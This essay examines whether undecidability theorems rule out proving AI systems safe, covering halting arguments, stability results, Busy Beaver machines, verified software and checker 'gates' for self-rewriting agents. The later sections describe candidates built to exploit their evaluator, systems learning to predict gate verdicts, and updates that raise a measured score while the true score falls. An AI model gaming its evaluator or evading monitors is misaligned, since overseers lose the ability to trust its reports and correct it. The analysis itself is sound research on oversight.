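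*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites their result as a fundamental limit on monitoring deployed systems. That is correct for a monitor that must catch every harmful action and never block a harmless one. The paper also discusses practical weaknesses of monitors, such as agents behaving differently when they know they are being watched. These are a separate and probably more pressing problem.

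Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to a superintelligence by assuming that its program, R, can simulate any Turing machine and that R's language contains an operation that harms people. The argument can apply to a single fixed program because a question about one program can be undecidable if it covers infinitely many inputs. If R runs whatever program it receives as input, no algorithm can decide for every input whether R will do harm.

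But a safety guarantee must cover every input, and some input makes such an R run a harmful program. Any system that fits the assumption is therefore provably unsafe, which is a good reason not to build one.

The proof also includes a case in which running arbitrary programs is safe. It depends on HaltHarm being unable to do harm while it is still running T, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. This guarantee covers every possible T, including those whose behaviour nobody can predict. An AI system that ran arbitrary code only in perfect isolation could therefore carry out any computation without that code harming anyone. Real isolation is hard to achieve, but for reasons other than the halting problem.

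In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge distinguished arbitrary programs from particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER also questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, but people don't compute things at random, and engineers could in principle build a highly capable AI that doesn't either.

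This reply is right about the logic but less convincing in its claim that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state Turing machines that researchers believed, but couldn't prove, would never halt. Nobody had designed those machines to be difficult; they were left over when researchers went through the possible five-state machines.

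In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge published a computer-checked proof that settled which five-state machines halt. So these machines did have proofs, as CSER would expect, but finding them took mathematicians decades, even though each machine's program is a table with only ten entries. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and have dangerous unintended consequences.

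Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to show that programs meet their specifications. They rejected it for superintelligence because it works only on highly restricted programs, while a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as input. The language isn't a good reason to reject verification, because a language that can express every program can also express very simple ones, such as CSER's example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. The range of inputs is a more serious problem, because a proof would have to cover all of them.

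### From one constructed agent to every language model

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues go further than Alfonseca and colleagues. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (PNAS Nexus, April 2026), they claim that full alignment is impossible and offer a proof. They propose that people instead rely on many different AI agents to keep one another in check.

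The proof is in a supplement to the article. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, consider an agent based on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The agent's parameters may change over time. It converges if, for every input, its output settles down to a stable answer as the agent evolves. The argument then has four steps:

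1. For a Turing machine M and an input x, define an agent A<sub>M</sub> that simulates M on x as part of its internal processing.
2. If M halts, the agent's outputs settle on a constant value. If M doesn't halt, they keep changing for ever.
3. An algorithm that decided whether A<sub>M</sub> converges would therefore solve the halting problem, so convergence is undecidable for A<sub>M</sub> "and by extension, any LLM AI agent".
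4. Steering an AI's behaviour is impossible for exactly the same reason.

The first two steps give a valid reduction. If we can build an agent A<sub>M</sub> for every M, no algorithm can decide convergence for all agents. To make this a theorem about language models, we would also have to show that an LLM agent can simulate any Turing machine, which the supplement assumes. The assumption is plausible for an agent with unlimited external storage, but not for a model that can only work with a fixed amount of text.

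The argument fails when extended to any LLM agent. A proof that no method works for every agent in a class doesn't rule out a proof about a particular agent in it. For example, a language model whose parameters never change, which keeps no memory between questions and always picks the most probable next word, gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so it provably converges.

Gumbau Mezquita similarly states in one corollary that any non-trivial alignment property "of a Turing-complete AGI" is undecidable. He is more careful about finite machines. In reply to Melo and colleagues, who propose restricting AI to designs that always halt, he argues only that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite hardware configurations. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But a developer certifying one system on one set of computers doesn't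 need a method that covers all possible hardware, at least if the system doesn't modify itself.

The fourth step of the supplement's argument, from prediction to steering, is also wrong. Suppose we put a filter around A<sub>M</sub> that lets its first thousand outputs through and replaces every later one with the word "stop". The combined system converges for every M, whether or not M halts. This filter would make the agent useless, but it shows that we can sometimes control a system without being able to predict what it would have done on its own.

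Convergence also differs from alignment, since an agent could settle on giving harmful advice, or never settle because it keeps rewording good advice. As with the billiard-ball automaton, one question about a family of agents can be undecidable even though another property is easy to prove for all of them.

This proof depends only on the halting problem and doesn't use computational irreducibility. The supplement also says that sufficiently expressive systems exhibit "irreducible behaviour that cannot be fully controlled", but it doesn't derive the lack of full control from the irreducibility. The article's experiments, in which language models debated ethical questions while some agents tried to change the others' opinions, don't bear on the theorem.

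### Undecidable stability

Mathematicians have also proved undecidability results about stability itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy define stability as a system's tendency to return to a desired set of states after a disturbance. If those are the states in which an AI system has its intended goal, this definition is close to what people want from goal stability.

*The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 1999) is about systems that resemble simple recurrent neural networks, which feed their output back in as their next input. The state of each system is a list of n numbers. At each step, the system multiplies the list by a fixed matrix A, then changes any number above 1 to 1 and any number below −1 to −1. The next state is σ(Ax), where x is the current state and σ is the function that limits the numbers to this range.

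The system is globally asymptotically stable if it approaches zero from every starting state and never strays far when it starts close to zero. When the state is a single number and A = 0.5, the state halves at each step, so the system is stable. When A = 2, the system isn't stable, because a state that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1, where it stays.

With many numbers, the clipping can make the behaviour as complicated as that of any computer program. Blondel and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every matrix of rational numbers, whether the system is globally asymptotically stable. They first showed that such systems can simulate Turing machines by storing the tape in the digits of the numbers. This only makes questions about particular starting states undecidable, whereas stability concerns all starting states, including those that don't represent any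 sensible computation. They therefore used a theorem by Hooper, which shows that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every possible configuration of its tape and internal state. For each Turing machine, they constructed a system that is stable exactly when the machine halts from every configuration.

But whenever one of these systems is stable, a search can prove it. We first check, by a routine calculation, that repeatedly multiplying by A without clipping would shrink every list towards zero. We then take all states whose numbers lie from −1 to 1 and calculate where they can be after one step, two steps and so on. If after some step all their numbers lie strictly between −1 and 1, no clipping will ever happen again, and every state must shrink to zero. Blondel and colleagues credit the control theorist Eduardo Sontag with observing that this search succeeds for every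 stable system.

So the question is undecidable even though every stable system has a proof of its stability. The undecidability comes from unstable systems, on some of which the search runs for ever. With "keeps G for ever" it is the other way round:

| Question | Can a search confirm every yes? | Can a search confirm every no? |
|---|---|---|
| Does M halt on w? | Yes, by running M | No |
| Does the agent keep to the aisle rule for ever? | No | Yes, by trying longer and longer sequences of inputs |
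| Is the saturated linear system stable? | Yes, by following the set of possible states | No |

Searching for a proof of stability may be impractical. Blondel and colleagues also showed that, for any computable formula based on n, some systems that reach zero from every starting state take longer to do so than the formula gives.

The result also depends on which matrices we include. If A is symmetric, so that any two numbers influence each other equally, the routine calculation is enough to decide whether the system is stable. The systems in the theorem are also poor models of a working AI in that they receive no inputs, and the stable ones fade to zero and do nothing.

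*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for neural networks that have only four units per layer and repeatedly take their own output as their next input. Even approximating the lowest output such a network can reach is computationally hard when the number of steps is limited, and undecidable when it isn't.

*Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a resting point is stable when polynomials describe how a system moves. This answers a question that the mathematician Vladimir Arnold posed in 1976. A resting point is stable if a system that starts close enough to it stays close. Korda took a fixed machine with an undecidable halting problem and, for each input, wrote down polynomial equations whose resting point is stable exactly when the machine halts on that input. Korda obtained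 the result with the help of AI systems and published a version that the proof checker Lean can verify.

*Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) proves a similar theorem. As with Blondel's systems, an algorithm can eventually find a proof of stability for every stable system in this class. Each proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system moves and so forces it towards the resting point.

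Löfberg (2026) explains in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* that undecidability doesn't automatically carry over from a broad class of systems to a narrower one. Many factories run industrial processes with model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller predicts the effects of its possible actions, picks the best plan, carries out the first part and then plans again. Engineers already knew that these controllers belong to a class for which stability is undecidable, but stability might still have been decidable for MPC itself. So Löfberg showed how to reproduce each of Blondel's systems exactly with an MPC controller, and used this to prove that stability is undecidable for MPC even when the controller plans only one step ahead.

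Extending the supplement's result from constructed agents to language-model agents as a class would have required this kind of argument. Even then, the result would apply to the class and not to each agent in it. Engineers still use MPC and prove that particular controllers are stable, often by designing for stability from the start. For example, they may require every plan to end in a region from which they already know how to bring the system safely to rest.

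## Can one particular system be beyond proof?

An engineer who wants to prove that one controller is stable can mostly ignore theorems about whole classes of controllers. Pessimists have a stronger argument, which is that whatever formal system the engineer uses, some true statements have no proof in it, and "this controller keeps its goal forever" could be one of them.

### An agent that ZFC cannot prove stable

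Most mathematicians work, at least implicitly, in ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). Its axioms are about sets, but they are strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics, including facts about programs. A computer can go through all ZFC proofs one by one.

This lets us build an agent whose stability ZFC can't prove. Let G again be the warehouse's aisle rule, and H the goal of shipping as fast as possible. At every step, the agent, B, acts on G and checks one more candidate proof. If it ever finds a valid ZFC proof that B keeps G for ever, it deletes G and pursues H.

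1. Suppose B switches to H at some step. It must have found a ZFC proof that it never switches. But we could also write out its run up to that step as a ZFC proof that it does switch, so ZFC would contradict itself.
2. So if ZFC is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, B keeps G for ever.
3. In that case ZFC contains no proof that B keeps G, because B would eventually find the proof and switch.

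This argument applies Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, to an agent. It works for every consistent formal system that can express basic facts about programs and whose proofs a computer can list. We could add "B keeps G" to ZFC as a new axiom, but we could then build another agent whose goals the enlarged system can't prove stable. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a similar argument for a Turing machine.

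Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows quickly. Steps 1 and 2 are simple enough to carry out inside ZFC, so ZFC proves that if ZFC is consistent, then B keeps G. If ZFC also proved its own consistency, it would prove that B keeps G, which is impossible by step 3. A consistent ZFC therefore can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, a close relative, causes trouble for agents that try to prove things about their successors.

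We can still prove that B is stable if we add to ZFC the assumption that ZFC is consistent, since we have just shown that B then keeps G for ever. Anyone who accepts a ZFC proof that some other agent is safe already relies on this assumption, because an inconsistent system proves everything.

Nobody would want to build B, which abandons its goal as soon as someone proves that it won't. It would be more worrying if programs that nobody designed to defeat a proof system also had unprovable properties. The best evidence on this comes from research into the Busy Beaver problem.

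### Every five-state machine has a proof

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can run on a blank tape before it halts. The answer, S(n), is the number of steps taken by the longest-running machine that halts. To find S(n), researchers have to settle whether each n-state machine halts. In effect, they survey all small programs, almost none of which anyone designed.

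The Busy Beaver Challenge's proof that S(5) = 47,176,870 covers every five-state machine. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table. Removing duplicates and tables with irrelevant differences leaves 181,385,789 machines. The collaboration wrote programs called deciders, each of which determines whether the machines in a large family halt, and verified everything with the proof checker Coq.

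Almost all of these deciders search for an inductive invariant, which is a set of configurations that contains the starting one, that no step leads out of, and that includes no halting configuration. Finding such a set proves that the machine never halts.

Only 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it starts to loop, so no computer could have found the loop by running the machine one step at a time. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had found S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

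In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the collaboration's monthly newsletter, the translation was complete 11 days later. This makes a bug in Coq a less likely source of error.

### Antihydra

Some six-state machines are much harder. The best known is Antihydra, which in effect does the following arithmetic. It starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. In each round it adds 2 to the counter if the number is even, and subtracts 1 if the number is odd. It then increases the number by half of itself, rounded down. Antihydra halts if the counter ever reaches −1.

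| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Counter after the round | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Antihydra almost certainly never halts. Even and odd numbers seem to turn up like heads and tails in fair coin tosses, and if so, the counter rises by half a point per round on average. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of about 275 billion rounds, after which the counter stood above 137 billion. If the remaining rounds were coin tosses, the chance of the counter ever falling to −1 would be less than one in 10<sup>28,000,000,000</sup>.

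This is extremely strong evidence, but the numbers aren't coin tosses, and nobody has proved that they will keep behaving like coin tosses. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can predict that a machine will certainly halt when it provably never does. If we built a warehouse agent that followed the aisle rule until Antihydra halted, nobody could currently prove that it would keep its goal.

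Antihydra resembles the Collatz problem, a famously hard question about a rule that halves even numbers but triples odd numbers and adds 1. In 1972 John Conway proved that no algorithm can answer every question of a more general Collatz type. That result is also about a class, so it doesn't show that Antihydra in particular lacks a proof. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, call it speculative that any of the known six-state machines come close to the limits of ZFC. Their AI system at Google DeepMind found exact Collatz-like descriptions of eleven more six-state machines and proved the descriptions correct in Lean, but did not settle whether any of the eleven halts.

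The number of unsolved six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell from 1,064 at the end of July 2026 to 608 by 30 October, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of the progress to the growing use of AI solvers. So the fact that a machine is still unsolved is weak evidence that it has no proof.

The same issue reports that in September Joseph Shunia presented a larger machine, with 120 states, that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. Nobody could then prove that it would run for ever. On 20 November Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported a claimed proof of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so we now know that the machine never halts.

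### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

For some machines, we know that ZFC can't prove they run for ever. One such machine goes through every proof in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF can't prove that it does. ZFC can't prove it either, because ZF and ZFC prove that exactly the same machines run for ever.

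Such a machine can be small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records, starting with a 7,910-state machine that Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published in 2016. The record was 432 states until October 2026, when it was broken four times in eleven days, mostly with the help of AI. The smallest known machine now has 215 states and is by Vladimir Reshetnikov, with a computer-checked proof.

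ZFC can therefore settle every five-state machine but not every 215-state machine, and nobody knows the smallest number of states at which it fails. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it already fails at 20 states. In a 2025 post, *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he suggested that it might fail as early as seven, eight or nine.

A stronger theory can prove that some machines run for ever when a weaker one can't. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), in November 2026 the user svennik-alt-account used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. If New Foundations is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs for ever. ZFC can, because it can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

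| States | The machine halts exactly when | What we know |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Antihydra) | The counter reaches −1 | Still open in October 2026 |
| 120 | The Riemann hypothesis is false | It never halts, since the hypothesis is true |
| 192 | New Foundations is inconsistent | It never halts, as ZFC proves |
| 215 | ZF is inconsistent | It never halts if ZF is consistent, but ZFC can't prove this |

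We can deal with the 215-state machine in the same way, by adding the axiom "ZF is consistent" to ZFC. The new theory proves at once that the machine never halts. But we have to trust the new axiom, and there will be further machines whose halting the new theory can't prove either way.

How much trust this takes depends on what we want to prove. For a safety property, such as "no robot ever enters an occupied aisle", the theory only has to be consistent. If the agent broke the rule at some step, the theory could prove the violation from the record of the run up to that step. This would contradict any proof in the theory that the rule is never broken.

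A consistent theory can still prove a false liveness property. Suppose we add the false axiom "ZF is inconsistent" to ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, so is the new theory, because ZFC can't refute the axiom. But the new theory proves that the 215-state machine will eventually halt, when in fact it never does. In the same way, a consistent but mistaken theory could prove that every order will ship when one never will.

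A large AI system contains far more instructions than a 215-state Turing machine, so it is large enough to have behaviour that can't be settled in ZFC. But size alone doesn't make a property hard to prove. If a program has a million instructions and none of them can send a command to a robot, it is easy to prove that the program will never send a robot into an occupied aisle.

### One program that runs every program

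AI agents often write code and run it, so the most relevant case is a single program that accepts other programs as input. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) described the first such program, the universal machine. Its code never changes, but no algorithm can decide for every input program whether the machine will halt when it runs that program.

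Other properties are easy to prove for all inputs at once. Suppose the warehouse agent runs code through an interpreter, a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. The computer's memory consists of numbered cells:

- Cells 0 to 9 hold the interpreter's own notes, such as which instruction comes next.
- Cells 10 to 999 hold the warehouse's goal file.
- Cells from 1,000 upwards, without limit, belong to the program that the interpreter is running.

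Before the program writes to a cell, the interpreter checks the cell's number. If the number is below 1,000, the interpreter stops the program. Otherwise it carries out the write.

We can now prove that the program never writes outside its own region and that the goal file never changes. The interpreter's code writes to memory in only two places. One updates the notes in cells 0 to 9, and the other runs only after the check has found a number of at least 1,000. So no step changes cells 10 to 999, and by induction they stay the same forever.

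This proof covers every program that the interpreter could run, including Antihydra and the 215-state machine. It would be just as short if a superintelligence had written them. We still can't decide in general whether a program will ever write a 7 into cell 5,000, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that. An unchanged goal file gives us stability only on the text reading. To guarantee the aisle rule, we would also need to prove something about the commands that reach the robots.

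### What engineers have proved about real software

Engineers have proved a property like this for a real kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, always behaves as its specification requires. Two years later Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved that programs running on seL4 can change only the memory they have permission to change, whatever else they do.

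The first proof was about 200,000 lines long, more than 20 lines for each line of code. It took about 20 person-years, including developing tools that later projects could reuse, whereas designing and writing the kernel took about two. The proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level code were correct. The memory guarantee also depends on someone setting up the permissions properly.

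The CompCert compiler, which translates C programs into machine code, also has to handle arbitrary programs. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that he and his colleagues had proved that the translation preserves each program's behaviour, provided that the C language defines what the program should do. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. CompCert can't determine whether the program it translates will halt, but the proof doesn't require this, because the theorem only relates the translation's behaviour to that of the original.

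The proof made a practical difference. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no errors in the parts that Leroy's team had verified, although they found some in other parts.

There are even useful tools for proving that programs halt. In 2006 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko described one that could handle more than 20,000 lines of code, and tried it on Windows device drivers. Such tools look for a quantity that falls each time a loop repeats and can't fall for ever, such as the number of orders left on a list. On a loop that follows the Collatz rule until it reaches 1, the tool would probably find no such quantity and give no answer. It doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because it doesn't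 give an answer for every program. This limitation does little harm in practice, since few device drivers contain such a loop.

These projects show that engineers can prove important facts about programs in daily use despite the theorems. But the programs are small compared with an AI system, and their specifications are about memory, translation and halting, which are much easier to define than human interests. Such proofs may also take less work now than they did for these projects. The Lean translation of the S(5) proof suggests that AI can now do in days some of the work that used to take specialists much longer.

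### Who has to prove what?

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from building a reliable calculator. But they argue that anyone who claims an AI system is safe has to show it, and that for complex computation, "unpredictability is the default". A highly intelligent system is probably universal, meaning that it can run any computation, at least if it can store data in its environment. They conclude that builders must find a way to make highly intelligent systems that are not universal.

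They are right to put the burden of proof on builders, because the possibility of a proof is no reason to trust a system before anyone has found one. But they ask builders to prove the wrong thing. Builders need to prove the property they care about, whether or not the system is universal. The programs on seL4 can carry out any computation that fits in memory, and the theorem about their permissions still holds. The interpreter above has unlimited memory and is fully universal. A program can also be perfectly predictable and still dangerous, such as one that sends a robot into aisle 4 every morning at nine.

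Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give an argument meant to apply to each highly intelligent system individually. They assume that no intelligent system can predict with certainty what it will conclude before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple algorithm could predict whether the system will behave safely, the system could run that algorithm on itself and know the result in advance. They conclude that no such algorithm exists. They admit that they can't derive the assumption from first principles and that they rely on its plausibility.

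Even if we grant the assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can predict that its decision will stay within a limit without predicting the decision itself. A chess program that only considers legal moves can predict that its move will be legal before it searches for one. The warehouse program could likewise predict that it won't send a robot into an occupied aisle before it has chosen a route. The argument is stronger against a system that weighs the aisle rule against other considerations and might decide to break it, which is a good reason to build the rule in as a limit on the options.

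Kuhn's shorter post, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, repeats the remaining claim, which is about the default. A reader replied that very few algorithms can be analysed without running them, just as most sequences can't be compressed. The reader added that this makes bugs hard to find, because any slip turns the intended program into an unpredictable one. The five-state machines are some evidence against the view that so few programs can be analysed, because automatic methods worked on nearly all of them, although nobody had designed the machines for that. But many of those machines do very little, so they may be a poor guide to programs that do something useful.

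If builders can choose which program to write, it matters less how common provable programs are. The seL4 team designed its kernel and the proof together, and avoided features of C that would have made the proof harder. Builders have less of this freedom when they train an AI system, because they choose the training procedure that produces the program, not the program itself.

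## Can a checker guarantee the goals of a system that rewrites itself?

The warehouse program adjusts itself every night, so its builders never see most of the versions that will run. A proof that today's version keeps the aisle rule proves nothing about tomorrow's, which doesn't exist yet.

We can describe the nightly change with an update rule, a procedure that takes the text of the current program, including whatever the system learned during the day, and returns the text of the next one. Gumbau Mezquita requires only that the rule is computable and always finishes. A gate is an automatic checker that checks the current program and the proposed one, then approves or rejects the change. If it rejects the change, the current program stays in place.

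AI agents that improve themselves already work roughly like this. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a cycle in which an agent proposes changes, selects one by its estimated usefulness, checks whether it is authorised to make that change, and then adopts it or sets it aside. In this cycle, a good score counts as evidence that a change is useful, but not as permission to adopt it.

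A system that rewrites itself is still a program. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that one fixed program can simulate all of the system's rewrites by storing its current version and update rule as data and running them. The undecidability theorems therefore apply to self-modifying systems, but so do the methods for proving properties of a program that runs other programs.

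Rewriting doesn't always make a system hard to analyse. Touili and Ye (2019), in *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code*, studied machine code that overwrites its own instructions, a common trick in malware. Their model is a machine with a finite list of rules and a stack of unlimited height, on which it can add or remove items only at the top. Some of its rules replace one rule with another from a fixed collection. If the collection has 20 rules, at most 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, sets of rules can be in force. Treating the current set as part of the machine's state turns it into an ordinary stack machine, and algorithms can work out everything such a machine can reach. But it can't carry out every computation, and unlike an AI agent that writes new code, it never writes a rule from outside the collection.

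### A candidate whose behaviour depends on the verdict

Moser and colleagues proved in October 2026 that no gate for general programs can always reach a verdict while never approving a change that isn't an improvement and never rejecting one that is. In their simple scoring system, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. A change is an improvement if it raises the score.

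Suppose that a gate V has all three properties. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. We write a candidate q that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q, and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

1. If V approves, q outputs 0. Its score is 0, so V has approved a change that isn't an improvement.
2. If V rejects, q outputs 1. Its score is 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

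V is wrong either way. The program q can refer to its own text by Kleene's recursion theorem, which we used earlier to build an agent that a given checker gets wrong. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. For example, if the score is 1 for keeping the aisle rule and 0 for breaking it, a candidate built this way breaks the rule exactly when the gate approves it.

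Moser and colleagues say that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add an explicit candidate, q, which they see as a formal version of a system that learns to exploit its evaluator. A sound gate rejects q and loses little, since nobody needs a program that is good only because the gate rejected it. The practical danger is that a system that sees many verdicts can learn to predict them and then propose changes that pass for the wrong reasons.

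Moser and colleagues show that no gate can always find an improvement when the system proposes at least one, even if the gate doesn't have to judge every candidate and can read the code that generates the proposals. They construct a generator that proposes one new candidate and otherwise only copies of the present program. The candidate outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if not. Picking it is therefore a mistake, but if the gate doesn't pick it, it misses the only improvement.

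Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always finishes, and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time on every proposal. Since it finishes on every sequence of tosses, there is a limit to how many tosses it can use on a given proposal. An ordinary program could therefore try all the sequences up to that limit, calculate the exact probability of approval, and approve if this is at least one half. That program would be a gate that never makes a mistake, which is impossible.

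Developers can also keep the gate's code secret, which makes the bad candidate harder to construct. But the candidate still exists, and a system can learn about the gate from its verdicts. A gate that remembers earlier proposals has the same weakness, because in each memory state it acts as a separate gate with its own bad candidate. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, though people also make mistakes.

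### What a time limit restores

The impossibility disappears if we limit the amount of computation. Say a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, the gate considers at most B proposals, and generating each proposal takes at most a fixed number of steps. The gate can then generate the proposals, run each for at most T steps and pick the first that scores higher than the present program. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, picks only a proposal that scores higher, and finds one whenever one exists among the proposals. They checked this theorem and the two impossibility theorems in Lean.

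The candidate q is no longer a problem. To compute the verdict, q would have to run the gate, but the gate runs each candidate for up to T steps and does other work too. So q runs out of time and scores 0. The gate may calculate a different limit for each proposal, as long as it sets the limit before running the candidate.

The result also holds for an agent that interacts with its surroundings, if there are finitely many possible actions and observations, a limit on computing time per step, a fixed number of steps, and exact probabilities for what happens next. But with ten possible sensor readings at each step, a run of 100 steps has up to 10<sup>100</sup> possible histories. No computer could check them one by one, although there may be faster ways to get the same answer.

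### Every update approved, every update worse

A gate with a time limit guarantees a higher score only as measured under that limit. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls.

In this example, a program is tested on ten planning problems, numbered 0 to 9, with a time limit of T steps for each. Its measured score is the number of problems it solves within the limit, and its true score is the number it would solve with no limit. The program has six versions, numbered 0 to 5. Version i solves the first i problems immediately, stops without solving the last i, and solves the rest only after idling for T + 1 steps.

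| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At each update, the program becomes fast on one problem and loses the ability to solve another. The gate measures only the gain, because the old program's answer to the lost problem came too late to count. All five updates meet the gate's standard, so it approves them, and the final system solves half as many problems as it did at the start.

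The example is artificial, since real programs don't idle on purpose, and developers would probably wonder why a program that works so well scores 0. But the sequence can occur without an adversary or a program that refers to itself. Optimisers under a deadline also often trade slow, careful work for quick results on fewer tasks.

Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. With a long enough limit, version 0 would score 10 and version 5 would score 5, so the loss would be obvious. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the system adapts to the schedule of these longer evaluations.

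The scores diverge because the gate is sound only for the measured score. Suppose instead that it approves only programs that actually keep the aisle rule. If the first version keeps the rule, every later version does too, however many updates there are, because the rule is an inductive invariant of the sequence. This holds only if the gate approves every version before it runs and no update changes the gate.

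### Gates that demand a proof

Such a gate can require a valid proof with every proposed change. Like the proof-based checker for fixed agents, this gate is sound if its axioms are true, but it must miss some good candidates. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. Their example is the Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

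By going through all possible proofs, an algorithm can list every pair of programs that the gate could ever approve, but none can list every pair in which the second program improves on the first. That would mean recognising every old program that scores 0, including those that score 0 because they run for ever. So the gate must miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, adding those pairs to the first list would give a complete list of improvements, which no algorithm can produce.

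If a new program outputs 1, we can prove it by running the program, and we can prove in the same way that the old one stops with some other output. With this score, the checker therefore misses an improvement only when the old program runs forever and nobody can prove that it does, and few developers would be trying to improve such a program.

The aisle rule is a more realistic case because the difficulty lies with the new program. By the same argument, the gate misses infinitely many good candidates, but that number is a poor measure of what is lost. Adding an unused line to a program gives a different program that does the same thing, so even one missed candidate comes with infinitely many trivial variants.

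### Gates that sometimes make mistakes

Most gates in use today are tests or trained classifiers, which sometimes approve a bad change. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a system with such a gate can keep improving forever while the total risk stays limited.

Let δ<sub>n</sub> be the chance that the gate approves an unsafe change in round n. The sum of these chances over endless rounds can stay finite only if δ<sub>n</sub> shrinks. If δ<sub>n</sub> = 1/n², for example, the sum is about 1.64. But if the gate can't fully separate safe changes from unsafe ones, making it approve fewer unsafe changes also makes it approve fewer safe ones. Scrivens proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that the chance of approving a safe change is at most C × δ<sub>n</sub><sup>β</sup>, where C is a constant and β is a number between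 0 and 1. If β = 3/4, this bound is C/n<sup>1.5</sup>, whose sum is also finite. The expected number of improvements is then finite, so the system eventually stops improving.

The theorem covers any δ<sub>n</sub> that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n<sup>p</sup> for some p > 1. Scrivens notes that slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), might in principle allow both limited risk and endless improvement. In practice, it is more useful to look at a finite number of rounds.

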